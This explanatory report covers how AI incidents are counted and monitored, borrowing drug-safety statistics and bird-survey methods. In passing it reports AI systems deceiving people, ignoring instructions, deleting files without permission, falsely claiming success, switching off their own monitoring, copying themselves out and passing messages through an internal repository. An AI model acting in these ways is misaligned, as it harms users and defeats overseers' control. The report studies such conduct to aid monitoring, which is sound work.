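The best model placed the correct incident among its top three suggestions for 98.2% of the test reports and among its top ten for 99.0%. For a standard search method based on shared words, the figures were 58.4% and 66.6%. The full text was important, because titles alone gave only 77.2% for the top three. For example, after a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, one headline gave the number of workers treated as 54, and another gave the number who had gone to hospital as 24. Both articles give the same place, product and cause, but someone who read only the headlines could easily take them for two accidents.

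These scores are excellent, but the task was easier than the one editors face, because every report in the test belonged to an incident on the list. Editors must also recognize when a report describes something new. The program ranks incidents but has no equivalent of vigiMatch's threshold, below which two reports count as separate. An editor with ten plausible suggestions might attach the first report of a new kind of failure to an old incident that resembles it. A fairer test would include reports whose incidents the researchers had removed from the list and measure how often the program or the editor correctly found no match.

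AIM groups articles automatically but leaves duplicates that can badly distort trends. In a study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found eight relevant American entries in AIM for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an apparent increase of nearly tenfold. After they removed duplicates and articles that combined many cases, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, too few to show any trend.

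### When one failure affects thousands of people

Even perfect matching of reports would not settle what should count as one incident. A plane crash happens at one time and place, but an AI system can fail in the same way for thousands of people over several years.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Outsiders don't know exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. The harm has no clear end either, because many children went into foster care and families were left with severe financial burdens. AIID has a single entry for the whole affair, although each family could reasonably have had its own.

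AIID's entries about Tesla cars vary just as much in scale. One concerns a pile-up in a tunnel after a car suddenly braked. Another covers a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents, because the available reports did not give enough detail to separate the accidents. Entries about Russian disinformation also vary. One covers a single fake video about Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, while others each cover a long campaign. Simply counting entries gives all of these the same weight.

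*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* also describes variants, a category that AIID's editors have proposed for repeated failures. A variant involves the same AI system as an incident already in the database, has the same causes and does similar harm. If a translation program makes the same sexist error for thousands of users, editors could list the later cases as variants of the first instead of writing a full entry for each.

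This arrangement works well for a common failure whose cause is known, but editors who work from news articles often can't tell whether two failures have the same cause. Suppose an AI agent deletes folders on two laptops, in one case because the user's instruction was ambiguous and in the other because the agent ignored a clear instruction. The news stories could look identical, and if an editor listed the second case as a variant of the first, the more worrying failure would be hard to find.

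AIM's entries sometimes combine cases on a much larger scale. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is an AIM entry about a study of 698 incidents in which AI systems ignored instructions, deceived people or deleted files without permission. The researchers had already reduced 895 social media posts to those 698 incidents. AIM was right to group the entry's 15 articles, because they are all about the same study, but it then counted the whole study as one incident. It did so again with OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, which covers more than 300 cases reported in July 2026.

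A chart of AIM incidents would therefore show about a thousand cases as two. If a newspaper had covered one of the deleted inboxes separately, that case could have had its own entry and counted as much as the 700. AIM's unit is effectively the news story, which is reasonable for measuring what the press covers but a poor measure of how often AI systems misbehave.

### Events, people or failures

Suppose an update causes an AI agent to delete the wrong folder in 3,000 sessions. Most users have backups, but 900 people lose photographs or documents. Engineers trace 2,950 of the deletions to one fault and the other 50 to another. A reporting system could count 3,000 events, 900 people harmed or two faults, and a news-based database might enter all of it as one incident.

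Counting events is best for finding out how often something goes wrong and whether a repair worked. The company can divide 3,000 by the total number of sessions and compare the rate before and after the update. If it repairs the larger fault, the number of events falls by 98%, while the number of unrepaired faults falls only from two to one.

A count of people harmed is more useful to a regulator deciding which problem is most urgent, or to a court awarding compensation, but it is often much less certain. In the chatbot study, Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate how many harms each matching AIID entry represented. The estimates for the 12 entries for 2025 totaled between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, almost entirely because of two entries that described large numbers of cases. Sometimes nobody can identify the people harmed. One AIID entry covers a claim that YouTube recommended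 videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. This may have harmed public debate without measurably harming any particular viewer.

Engineers who want to repair a system, and researchers looking for new dangers, need a count of distinct failures. The fault behind 50 of the 3,000 deletions might be the more dangerous one, but it would be easy to overlook because it accounts for less than 2% of the events. Counting failures also keeps a familiar fault in one popular product from dominating the database.

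*The Agent Incident Registry* comes closest to this approach. Its curators began with 602 candidate records, linked those with the same identifiers, sources or quotations, or with similar titles or dates, and reviewed every proposed link by hand. This removed 115 duplicates and left 487 records. A campaign that affects many victims gets one record, as does a weakness that researchers have disclosed. Later exploitation of that weakness gets a separate record only if it has its own source and raises a separate question about actual harm. The curators warn that their records don't represent equal numbers of people.

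An AI database could support all three counts by keeping every report, grouping reports into events, and then grouping events by the failure that seems to have caused them. Each event could also include a range for the number of people harmed. The registry keeps a list of which candidates its curators merged and why, so others can check their decisions. A similar list would also let the AI database's editors undo mistakes. If they had first put all 3,000 deletions under one fault and later found the other in the company's logs, they could move the 50 events without losing any original reports.

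## Finding unusual patterns when total use is unknown

Mengesha and colleagues point out that, even without duplicates, a raw count of AI incidents mixes how much people use the systems, how often a use leads to harm, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm.

Drug regulators have the same problem, so they compare each drug's reports with those for other drugs. If liver failure accounts for 6% of the reports about one drug and 1% of the reports about all the others, that drug deserves a closer look, however many people take it. Specialists call this disproportionality analysis.

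It also saves a lot of reading. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs EudraVigilance, the European Union's database of suspected drug reactions. The database received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Nobody could read them all closely, so a program picks out the combinations of drug and reaction that staff should look at first.

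### Comparing shares of reports

Suppose that a database holds 3,000 reports about AI models. Of the 200 reports about model X, 12 concern deleted data. Of the 2,800 about other models, 30 do. An analyst would arrange them in a two-by-two table:

| | Deleted data | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | a = 12 | b = 188 | 200 |
| All other models | c = 30 | d = 2,770 | 2,800 |

Deletions make up 6% of the reports about model X and about 1.1% of the rest. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the first share by the second:

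PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (12 / 200) / (30 / 2,800) = 5.6

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares, which means dividing the deletion reports by the reports of anything else:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (12 / 188) / (30 / 2,770) = 5.9

The two are close whenever the event makes up a small part of the reports.

Both ratios can be used without figures on total use. If model X had twice as many users, or if its users became twice as likely to report any problem, the 12 and the 188 would both double and neither ratio would change. If users of every model became twice as likely to report deletions, the 12 and the 30 would double, the ROR would stay the same, and the PRR would fall only to 5.3. But neither ratio can correct for something that changes how likely people are to report one kind of problem with one model, such as a newspaper story about model X deleting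 files.

### Thresholds and small numbers

A high ratio based on a handful of reports can easily arise by chance. When Evans, Waller and Davis tried the PRR on Yellow Card data in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (2001), they therefore required at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the numbers in the table depart from what one would expect if the product and the event were unrelated. Values above 4 arise by chance less than one time in 20. Model X meets all three conditions, with 12 reports, a PRR of 5.6 and a chi-squared value of about 29.

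Many analysts now use a confidence interval instead. For model X, the 95% interval for the PRR runs from 2.9 to 10.8. Its lower end is above 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, list the usual rules:

| Measure | Usual conditions for a flag |
|---|---|
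| PRR, original rule | At least 3 reports, PRR of 2 or more, chi-squared of 4 or more |
| PRR or ROR, interval rule | At least 3 reports (sometimes 5), lower end of the 95% interval above 1 |
| Information component | Lower end of the 95% interval above 0 |
| Multi-item gamma-Poisson shrinker | Lower end of the 90% interval for the adjusted ratio at 2 or more |

The last two measures, both Bayesian, compare the number of reports with the number expected if the product were typical. In the example, 42 of all 3,000 reports concern deletions, so a typical model with 200 reports would have 2.8. Model X has 12, or 4.3 times as many. The information component is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, here about 2.1, so 0 means exactly as many reports as expected and each extra point means the ratio doubles.

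Bayesian methods start by assuming that a product is ordinary and gradually revise that assumption as reports accumulate. A few reports hardly change the estimate, but a large number bring it close to the plain ratio of actual to expected reports. One simple way to do this is to add half a report to both the actual and the expected number. If a model has one deletion report when 0.1 were expected, the plain ratio is 10, but the adjusted ratio is 1.5 / 0.6, or 2.5. With 100 reports when 10 were expected, the plain ratio is also 10, but the adjusted ratio is 9.6.

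According to Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Post-marketing safety concerns with pirfenidone and nintedanib*, the simple ratios raise more false alarms when reports are few, but the Bayesian methods are generally less sensitive and slower to detect a signal. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) notes that the different formulas can perform about equally well, and that the thresholds for flagging a signal affect the results much more. If there are too many false alarms, it recommends raising the minimum number of reports rather than the minimum ratio, because a high minimum ratio would miss drugs that raise a risk only moderately.

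Any threshold will produce some false alarms, because screening involves so many comparisons. With plenty of reports, chance would put the lower end of a 95% interval above 1 for about one unrelated pair in 40, so a program that screened 10,000 such pairs could raise about 250 false flags. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 drug safety studies, most of which had not dealt with this problem adequately.

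A flag is therefore only a reason to read the reports. Reviewers check whether the reaction is already on the drug's label, whether the reports contain enough detail, and whether the patients' histories are consistent with one another. Drug regulators would call the flagged pattern a signal only after these checks.

### When one product hides another

Now suppose that a faulty update to model Y produces 300 more deletion reports. Model X still has 12 deletions in 200 reports, but the other models now have 330 in 3,100:

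PRR = (12 / 200) / (330 / 3,100) = 0.56

Model X's ratio has dropped from far above the threshold to below 1, although the model itself hasn't changed. Drug safety specialists call this masking, and duplicate reports that haven't been merged can also cause it. A program would flag model Y, whose engineers might fix the update, but nobody would have a reason to look at X.

A product's other reports can also hide a problem. If 800 people complained about model X's new voice, its 12 reports of deletions would be 12 in 1,000 instead of 12 in 200. Model X's PRR would then fall to 1.1, even without the trouble at model Y.

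In very large drug databases, masking is common but seldom serious. *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses* (Maignen, Hauben and colleagues, 2014) examined almost 50,000 combinations of drug and reaction in EudraVigilance and Pfizer's database. About 60% of the combinations in EudraVigilance and 84% in Pfizer's database were masked at least slightly by another product. Important masking was rare and mostly affected reactions that people seldom report. Still, removing the products that did the most masking produced 974 new flags in EudraVigilance, and some of them were true signals.

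The effect can be severe for an individual reaction. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* examined reports of bone death in FAERS, the American database. As a check, it included 34 drugs that were not expected to cause the condition. Their odds ratios should have been around 1, but the median was 0.16. At that level, a drug with a real fivefold excess would have come out below 1 and looked harmless. Most of the cases involved either medicines that slow bone loss or HIV drugs that had been the subject of lawsuits. Removing every report that named one of these as a suspect raised the median to 0.38, and removing steroids as well raised it to 0.44.

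Cutroneo and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis without the products that might be causing the masking. Leaving model Y out of the comparison would bring X's ratio back to about 5.6. Anyone screening AI reports would probably have to do this routinely, because a few products can dominate a small database, as two did among the reports on AI medical devices.

### Why a high ratio is neither a risk nor a ranking

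A PRR of 5.6 means that deletions make up 5.6 times as large a share of model X's reports as of other models' reports. It does not mean that model X is 5.6 times as likely to delete data. Suppose that two models each handle a million sessions. The first receives 200 reports, 12 of them about deletions, and the second receives 2,000, 40 of them about deletions. Deletions make up 6% of the first model's reports and 2% of the second's, yet the second has more than three times as many deletion reports per session. A model that caused every kind of harm twice as often as other models could have an ordinary PRR for each kind.

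Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using these ratios to compare the safety of drugs. Studies that checked the ratios against proper estimates of risk found only a weak to moderate correlation, and only for some kinds of reaction. A low ratio doesn't show that a drug is safe, since masking or underreporting might explain it. Yet an examination of 100 randomly chosen disproportionality studies found that many overstated the evidence for a causal link or used the results to compare drugs.

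The ratio also depends heavily on the comparison group. Diabetes itself raises the risk of pancreatitis, so a diabetes drug may have a high ratio for pancreatitis when compared with all other drugs. Model X's high ratio for file deletions might have a similar explanation if X is a coding agent, because a chatbot without access to anyone's files cannot delete them. Suppose 400 of the 2,800 other reports concern coding agents, and those 400 include 28 of the 30 deletions. Deletions are then 7% of the reports about other coding agents, and X's ratio is 0.86 when compared only with those agents.

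Either comparison can mislead. The broad one makes model X look unusual when it is a typical coding agent, while the narrow one could hide that coding agents in general delete too much. Similarly, a new cancer drug that damages the heart may stand out against all medicines but not against other cancer drugs, many of which also damage the heart. Cutroneo and colleagues would start with the whole database and use narrower comparisons as a second check.

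### How well it finds known drug reactions

The clearest test of the method compared it with past regulatory decisions. EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) examined the reactions that regulators had added to the product information for 191 medicines between September 2003 and March 2007. Of these reactions, 405 were medically important. The researchers then ran PRR screening on the reports to see when it would have flagged each one.

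Screening flagged 217 of the 405 reactions (54%) earlier than the usual methods did, by an average of 2.45 years. It flagged another 79 later than the usual methods did and missed 109 (27%) during the study. Its sensitivity was therefore about 73%, but that figure includes the late flags, which are not much use as warnings. Screening produced 1,561 flags in total that needed assessment, about seven for every reaction it caught early.

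Seven assessments are worth doing for more than two years' warning of a serious reaction. But the average of 2.45 years covers only the cases where screening succeeded, and the study measured when a flag would have appeared, which may be well before anybody would have acted on it. The researchers concluded that regulators should add screening to their existing methods rather than replace them. All 405 reactions in the study were also ones that regulators eventually accepted. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence* warns that good results on established reactions may not carry over to emerging ones, because people report the two differently.

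Most flags also concern reactions that regulators already know about. Evans and colleagues applied their rule to the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports in Britain and got 481 flags. Of these, 70% were known reactions and 13% were probably effects of the patient's disease. The remaining 17%, or about 80 flags, needed further evaluation. Flags for known reactions are evidence that the method works, but they give reviewers more to read.

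This kind of monitoring still requires a lot of human review. In 2025, EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. The EU committee that assesses drug risks took up 60 confirmed signals that year, of which EMA staff had validated 33, about one for every 36 reviews. The potential signals came from the scientific literature as well as from screening, so this ratio does not measure how often statistical screening alone produces false alarms.

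For the events that worry them most, regulators check individual reports instead of relying on ratios. EMA keeps a list of designated medical events, which are conditions whose usual cause is a medicine, and staff look at any report of one, even if it is the only report. An AI reporting system could keep a similar list of events for which a single credible report would deserve attention, such as an agent switching off its own monitoring or copying itself to an outside server.

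### Trying it on AI models

No published study appears to have used disproportionality analysis on AI incidents, so nobody knows how well it would work. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) takes a related approach, but the statistical tools it defines include models for highly variable counts and for changes over time, which suit trends better than comparisons between products. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes a way to identify systemic harm from individual reports, but it excludes AI accident catalogues and uses only databases in which people describe their own experience with a specific system.

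A company that knows how many sessions its model has handled has little need for the method, because it can calculate reports per session. The method would be more useful to an outside body that receives reports about many companies' models but has no figures on their use. That body would face several problems that drug regulators mostly don't.

A drug's active ingredient stays the same for decades, but a company may change an AI model every few weeks and keep the name. Suppose 10 of the first 1,000 reports about a model concern deletions, then 6 of the next 50 do after an update. For other models, the figure is 30 of 2,800. The new reports on their own have a PRR of 11.2. Pooled with the older reports, they give a PRR of 1.4, and neither the original rule nor the interval rule would flag the model. An analyst who separates the versions can see the change but has far fewer reports about each.

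People who use an office assistant or a travel app may not know which company's model it runs on, let alone which version. Sidhu and colleagues note that evidence of an incident may be scattered among model developers, cloud providers and app makers. If model X's 12 deletion reports were filed under six different apps, two for each, no app would reach the minimum of three reports.

The counts are small. Editors added 148 incidents to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026. Divided among 50 systems and 20 kinds of failure, those incidents would average 0.15 per combination. Direct reports from users would help much more than a better formula. In the drug evidence, flags tend to be more precise early in a product's life, which is somewhat encouraging because AI models are rarely old.

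A more basic difficulty is that AI models may share the same faults. The calculation assumes that most products in the comparison group do not cause the event, which is reasonable for a database of thousands of unrelated medicines. But many AI products run on the same few models, and developers train different models in similar ways. If all the models tended to tell users that a failed task had succeeded, each would have a ratio of about 1 and none would stand out.

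### Behaviour that has no category

A program can count deletions only if somebody has labelled the reports consistently. Drug regulators use a shared medical dictionary, MedDRA, with terms at several levels of detail. EMA describes such a scheme as a precondition for automated screening and recommends using MedDRA's second most detailed level.

AI databases have no equally settled classification scheme. The AI Incident Database hosts several, and Sidhu and colleagues report that none covers all of its incidents. They also warn that categories can quickly go out of date. A scheme based on the technology that preceded transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

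The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* has grown from 10 categories to 13, adding psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation. A language model applies the labels, and its developers say it agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. However, the categories describe what happened to the victim. A deleted database might be grouped under property damage or financial loss with many incidents that had quite different causes, so screening by harm could easily miss a change in how AI agents behave.

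Under EMA's guideline, an analyst may combine two labels if a person reporting a single case couldn't reasonably be expected to choose between them. By that test, "the agent lied about making a backup" and "the agent wrongly believed it had made a backup" belong together for screening, even if investigators later separate them.

New kinds of behaviour are harder to detect. When a drug has an unexpected effect, the effect usually has a name already, such as a rash or liver failure, and only its link with the drug is new. An AI system may do something that nobody has named, as when models used OpenAI's internal software repository as a message board. A list of failures drawn up beforehand would probably not have included this, and people might have filed reports of it under "security", "unexpected output" and "other".

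Suppose three users report such a behaviour in model X and nobody has reported it in any other model. The PRR cannot be calculated, because that would mean dividing by zero. The Bayesian adjustment still gives a result. If 200 of 3,000 reports concern model X, the expected number of reports of this behaviour in X is 0.2. Adding half a report to both the observed and expected numbers gives 3.5 / 0.7, or 5. But this calculation is possible only once somebody has realised that the three reports describe the same behaviour.

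Software could help by grouping reports with similar wording, much as the program described earlier matches news articles to incidents. A person would still have to read the groups, including the one marked "other", and decide which ones to name. Editors would then need to apply each new label to the older reports that fit it. If they labelled only new reports, older models would appear never to have behaved in this way, and the program might flag the latest model for something older models had also done.

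## Telling more harm from more reporting

Suppose that users of a coding agent file 50 reports of deleted files in May and 100 in June. The agent may have become more dangerous, but the count alone cannot show that, because it is the product of three quantities:

reports = exposure × events per unit of exposure × probability that someone reports an event

Exposure is the amount of use, here the number of sessions. Say that the agent handled a million sessions in May, deleted the wrong files in one session out of 1,000, and 5% of the affected users reported it. That gives 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 50 reports. Several different changes could have produced June's 100:

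| | Sessions | Deletions per 1,000 sessions | Share reported | Deletions | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 1,000,000 | 1 | 5% | 1,000 | 50 |
| June, if use doubled | 2,000,000 | 1 | 5% | 2,000 | 100 |
| June, if the agent became twice as dangerous | 1,000,000 | 2 | 5% | 2,000 | 100 |
| June, if users became twice as likely to report | 1,000,000 | 1 | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| June, if all three changed | 3,000,000 | 0.5 | 6.7% | 1,500 | 100 |

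In the last row, each session is half as risky as in May, but the reports still double. The company knows the number of sessions, so it can rule out some of these explanations. To tell the others apart, it also needs to know how likely people are to report, which can change quickly.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which compares AI incidents with AI use, describes two opposing biases in the AI Incident Database. Public attention increases the number of incidents recorded, and because attention tends to grow with use, it can make incidents and use appear more closely linked than they are. But as AI becomes routine, journalists may stop covering failures they would once have reported. The paper suggests that the second effect is probably much larger, though it has no way to measure either.

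Openness about failures also raises the number of recorded incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* warns that companies with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible in its records, and that a single research website supplies the largest block of its sources. A company that starts publishing its failures can therefore look worse than one that doesn't publish them.

### Warnings and publicity

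Drug safety specialists use the term stimulated reporting for a rise in reports that comes from publicity or a rule change, with no rise in events. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) lists several studies that found it. In Italy, three out of four regulatory warnings led to more reports. In Australia, the reporting odds ratio rose after the press linked a sleeping drug to amnesia and strange behaviour during sleep, so disproportionality analysis did not correct for the effect of publicity.

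Most of these studies looked at one drug or one group of drugs, but Hoffman and colleagues compared the number of reports before and after FDA alerts for 100 drugs. For 43 of the drugs, they could also repeat the comparison around a sham alert, an arbitrary date five quarters before the real one. Reports rose by at least 50% over the following two quarters for 7 of the 43 drugs after the real alert, and for 7 after the sham. Over four quarters, they rose by that much for 12 drugs after the real alert and 12 after the sham. A few drugs showed clear stimulated reporting, but most did not.

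When the researchers counted only reports of the reaction named in the alert, reports rose by at least half over four quarters for 33 of 61 drug-reaction combinations after the sham alert, but for only 17 after the real one. A possible reason is that the four quarters after each sham alert were the four just before the real one, and growing numbers of reports may have led the FDA to issue the real alert. If so, the sham dates were not a neutral comparison.

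An alert can also change the other two factors. If 30% fewer patients take a drug after a warning, and those who have the reaction become 43% more likely to report it, the number of reports stays the same. The study counted reports without dividing them by prescriptions, so it could not detect this. Four of its five authors also worked for AdverseEvents, Inc., a company that analysed FDA reports. The study is good evidence that warnings don't always sharply increase reporting, but an analyst still has to check each case.

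One easy check for AI reports is to sort them by the date of the event instead of the date of the report. If a newspaper story in June prompts people to report deletions, some reports will describe deletions from January or March. If the agent became more dangerous in June, the extra reports should mostly describe events from June onwards. The check is less useful when people forget old events or no longer have the evidence.

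### Reports over a product's life

In 1984 J.C.P. Weber described how British reports about a group of anti-inflammatory painkillers changed the longer the drugs were on the market. Later writers generalized this into the Weber effect, a rule that reports about a new drug rise for two years, peak, and then fall quickly. If the rule held everywhere, a two-year-old drug would tend to look more dangerous than a five-year-old one for no medical reason.

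Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Weber Effect* that this summary omits Weber's claim that the decline came from mild reactions and that doctors kept reporting serious ones at a fairly constant rate. British guidelines of the time also told doctors to pay special attention to reactions during a drug's first two years.

The same researchers examined 334,984 American reports about 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010. On average, reports rose for about three quarters and then stayed level for the next 13. Of the 42 drugs with long enough records to test for a later decline, six showed a significant one. But the researchers had no figures on use. If twice as many patients take a drug and the number of reports stays the same, reports per patient have halved. They do cite another study that adjusted for use and also found no Weber effect.

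Reporting trends can differ even between drugs for the same disease. *Diverging Safety Signals* tracked European reports about three treatments for spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles. Reports about one of them, nusinersen, peaked at the end of its second year and then fell by about 16% a year. Reports about the other two didn't follow this pattern. Doctors may have stopped reporting familiar reactions to nusinersen, but patients may also have switched to another drug, so that fewer people were taking nusinersen.

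A decline in reports after launch can also reflect a real decline in harm. In Japan, all-case surveillance follows every patient who takes certain new drugs, so researchers know how many patients took the drug and depend much less on people choosing to report. *Effectiveness of drug safety measures* used such data for iguratimod, an arthritis drug. The incidence of reactions was highest just after launch and then gradually fell, and the number of reactions dropped significantly after the manufacturer introduced safety measures. Doctors may have looked harder for reactions at first, but the measures appear to have prevented some reactions.

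Reports about a new AI model could follow the same curve for either reason, because enthusiasts and journalists look for failures in its first weeks, while its developer is fixing them. It would be fairer to compare a new model's second month with the previous model's second month, not its twentieth. Even that comparison assumes that both launches had similar publicity and users.

### A change of rules in Europe

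The clearest example of stimulated reporting followed a change in European Union law. Legislation that took effect in 2012 asked member states to encourage patients to report drug reactions. After a transition that ended in November 2017, it also required companies to forward non-serious reports to EudraVigilance.

According to the European Medicines Agency's *2018 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2019), reports from the European Economic Area rose by 89% in 2018, to just over a million. Reports from patients and other consumers rose by 91%. The agency attributes both increases mainly to the requirement to send non-serious reports.

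German data support that explanation. In *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (2026) divided reports by the number of patients with at least one outpatient prescription. The rate rose from 5.6 reports per 10,000 patients in 2017 to 12.3 in 2018, so the increase did not come from a growing number of patients. But reports of serious reactions stayed between 2.9 and 3.4 per 10,000 from 2012 to 2020, and they should have risen too if drugs had suddenly become twice as dangerous. Non-serious reports grew from about 4,800 in 2012 to 52,000 in 2020, mostly because of reports from consumers.

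German patients could report before 2012, and online from 2009. Still, only 10% of German reports between 1978 and 2016 came from consumers, compared with about half between 2018 and 2021. A direct channel was evidently not enough to cause the jump in 2018. Drug companies had probably received many similar reports in earlier years, but those reports went no further, much as reports in Ho stopped at the municipal health directorate.

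Reports about children show the same break. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* (Leitzen, Dubrall and colleagues, 2021) found that German reports almost doubled between 2017 and 2018, while non-serious ones rose 3.7-fold. Germany had fewer children than in 2000, so population growth cannot explain the long-term rise. The route by which reports reached the European database also changed. The two German regulators forwarded 86% of these reports until the end of 2017, but only 26% in 2018.

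Serious reports were useful here because the new rule hardly affected them. AI databases could keep a similar comparison group by recording how each report arrived. If members of the SAFE scheme begin reporting near misses, or OpenAI publishes more incidents under its new process, editors could leave those reports out of any trend that starts before the change. A rise that also appears in the older channels would be more worrying.

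### How eBird measures effort

eBird makes this problem easier by recording how hard people looked as well as what they found. Suppose that birdwatchers report 10 kingfishers along a river in 100 hours one year and 20 in 400 hours a few years later. The count has doubled, but sightings per hour have halved, from 0.1 to 0.05.

Dividing reports by hours of observation only partly corrects for differences in effort. People see most of the common birds in the first few minutes, so a two-hour walk doesn't yield twice as many species as a one-hour walk. A longer route passes through more habitats, and three people notice more birds than one person does. Researchers therefore estimate separately how duration, distance, the number of observers and the time of day affect the chance of recording a species. They usually leave out very long outings because they can't tell where along the route the observer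 saw each bird.

The next step is to record absences. If an observer marks a checklist as complete, a researcher can enter a zero for each species that isn't on it. If 300 of 1,000 complete checklists include a kingfisher, its reporting frequency is 30%. When a birder stops just to report a rare owl, the researcher can't enter a zero for kingfishers, because the birder may have seen one without reporting it.

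But a zero can mean either that the bird was absent or that the observer missed it. Repeated visits help to separate the two. Suppose that observers visit 100 ponds twice each during a season when kingfishers stay put. They see a kingfisher on both visits at 18 ponds, on only one visit at 24, and on neither at 58. Let N be the number of ponds that have kingfishers, and p the chance of seeing one on a single visit to such a pond:

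- seen on both visits: N × p² = 18
- seen on exactly one visit: N × 2p(1 − p) = 24

Dividing the second equation by the first gives 2(1 − p) / p = 24 / 18, so p is 0.6. N is then 18 / 0.36, or 50. Observers saw kingfishers at 42 ponds and missed them at the other eight. The calculation assumes that nobody mistook another bird for a kingfisher, that all the occupied ponds were equally easy to search, and that missing the bird once didn't make a second miss more likely.

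Finally, researchers allow for differences in skill. They can estimate an observer's skill from how many species that person typically finds in a given time, compared with others in similar places. Adjusting for skill matters when the mix of observers changes. Suppose that a warbler lives at half of all sites, and that experts detect it there 80% of the time and beginners 40%. If experts submit 80% of the checklists, the warbler appears on 36% of them. If more beginners join and the experts' share falls to 50%, the figure drops to 30%, even though the warbler is as common as before.

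### A panel of AI users

The nearest AI equivalent would be a panel of people who log ordinary sessions as well as bad ones. An organiser would recruit members who together resemble AI users in general and, with their permission, use software to record each session's length, the model version, the type of task and the tools available to the model. After every session, members would answer a few questions about what the model did and, like eBird users submitting a complete checklist, confirm that they had reported every problem they noticed.

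Such a panel could supply the missing factor. Suppose the coding agent's sessions rise from 1 million in May to 1.2 million in June, while reports double from 50 to 100. If the panel finds one deletion per 1,000 sessions in both months, there were about 1,000 deletions in May and 1,200 in June. The share that users reported therefore rose from 5% to about 8%. Most of the increase in reports came from a greater willingness to report, and a little from greater use.

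Panel members would also miss some problems. A user who never opens the backup folder won't discover that it is empty. The organiser could have two reviewers independently check a sample of session logs and use the kingfisher calculation to estimate how many problems each misses. Their estimate would leave out problems that leave no trace in the logs. The organiser could also compare members' answers with the logs to see who notices false claims.

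The panel would have to be large. If 2,000 members each held 20 sessions, the panel would cover 40,000 sessions a week. At a rate of one deletion per 1,000 sessions, that would include about 40 deletions, enough to notice if the rate doubled. An event that happens once in a million sessions would turn up only about every 25 weeks, so finding rare dangers would still depend on volunteers' reports. Members might also watch an agent more closely and stop it sooner than other people would, because they know they will have to answer questions about it.

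No such panel appears to be running, so any rise in public reports is hard to interpret, including the 4.9-fold rise that the Loss of Control Observatory found on social media.

### AI incidents beside California's collision records

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, which Sophia Abraham and colleagues published in April 2026, used autonomous vehicles, which have better records, to test what a rise in AI incidents means. Companies that test these vehicles in California must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and disclose their mileage every year. The researchers compared these collisions with entries about autonomous vehicles in AIID.

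The monthly counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 no linear relationship. Allowing for a two-month delay in news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers also put each month into one of six phases, as public health agencies do with epidemics. These run from no evidence of any incident, through rare incidents and rapid expansion, to a persistently high level ("endemic and unmitigated"), then a lower one ("endemic and mitigated"), and finally rare incidents under effective control. The phases from AIID matched those from the DMV in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore:

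κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Perfect agreement would give 1, and chance would give 0.

News-based counts can be badly misleading. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged a pedestrian, and the company suspended its operations. Cruise's collisions in the DMV records then dropped from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. In AIID, incidents were slightly more frequent in the six months after the suspension than in the six before, which the researchers attributed to press coverage. The increase was too small to rule out chance, but AIID showed no sign of the drop.

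Between December 2020 and November 2024, AIID recorded 39 incidents while test vehicles drove 23.4 million miles in California, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly count was flat and the rate per mile fell slightly. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growing use rather than growing danger explains the number of incidents. In their own test, the decline in the rate had a p-value of 0.274, so it could easily be chance.

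The comparison also puts AIID at a disadvantage. AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in the first phase. The DMV series was never in that phase, so the two could not match in those months. In the other 39, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. AIID's entries also include incidents in other states and some that were not crashes, such as allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

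Small monthly counts also weaken the correlation. AIID had at most four incidents in any month. If a state recorded an average of nine collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and a database picked up 8% of them at random, the correlation between the two monthly counts would be only about 0.44. The figure of 0.123 is well below that, but some of its gap from 1 comes from small counts rather than journalists' choices.

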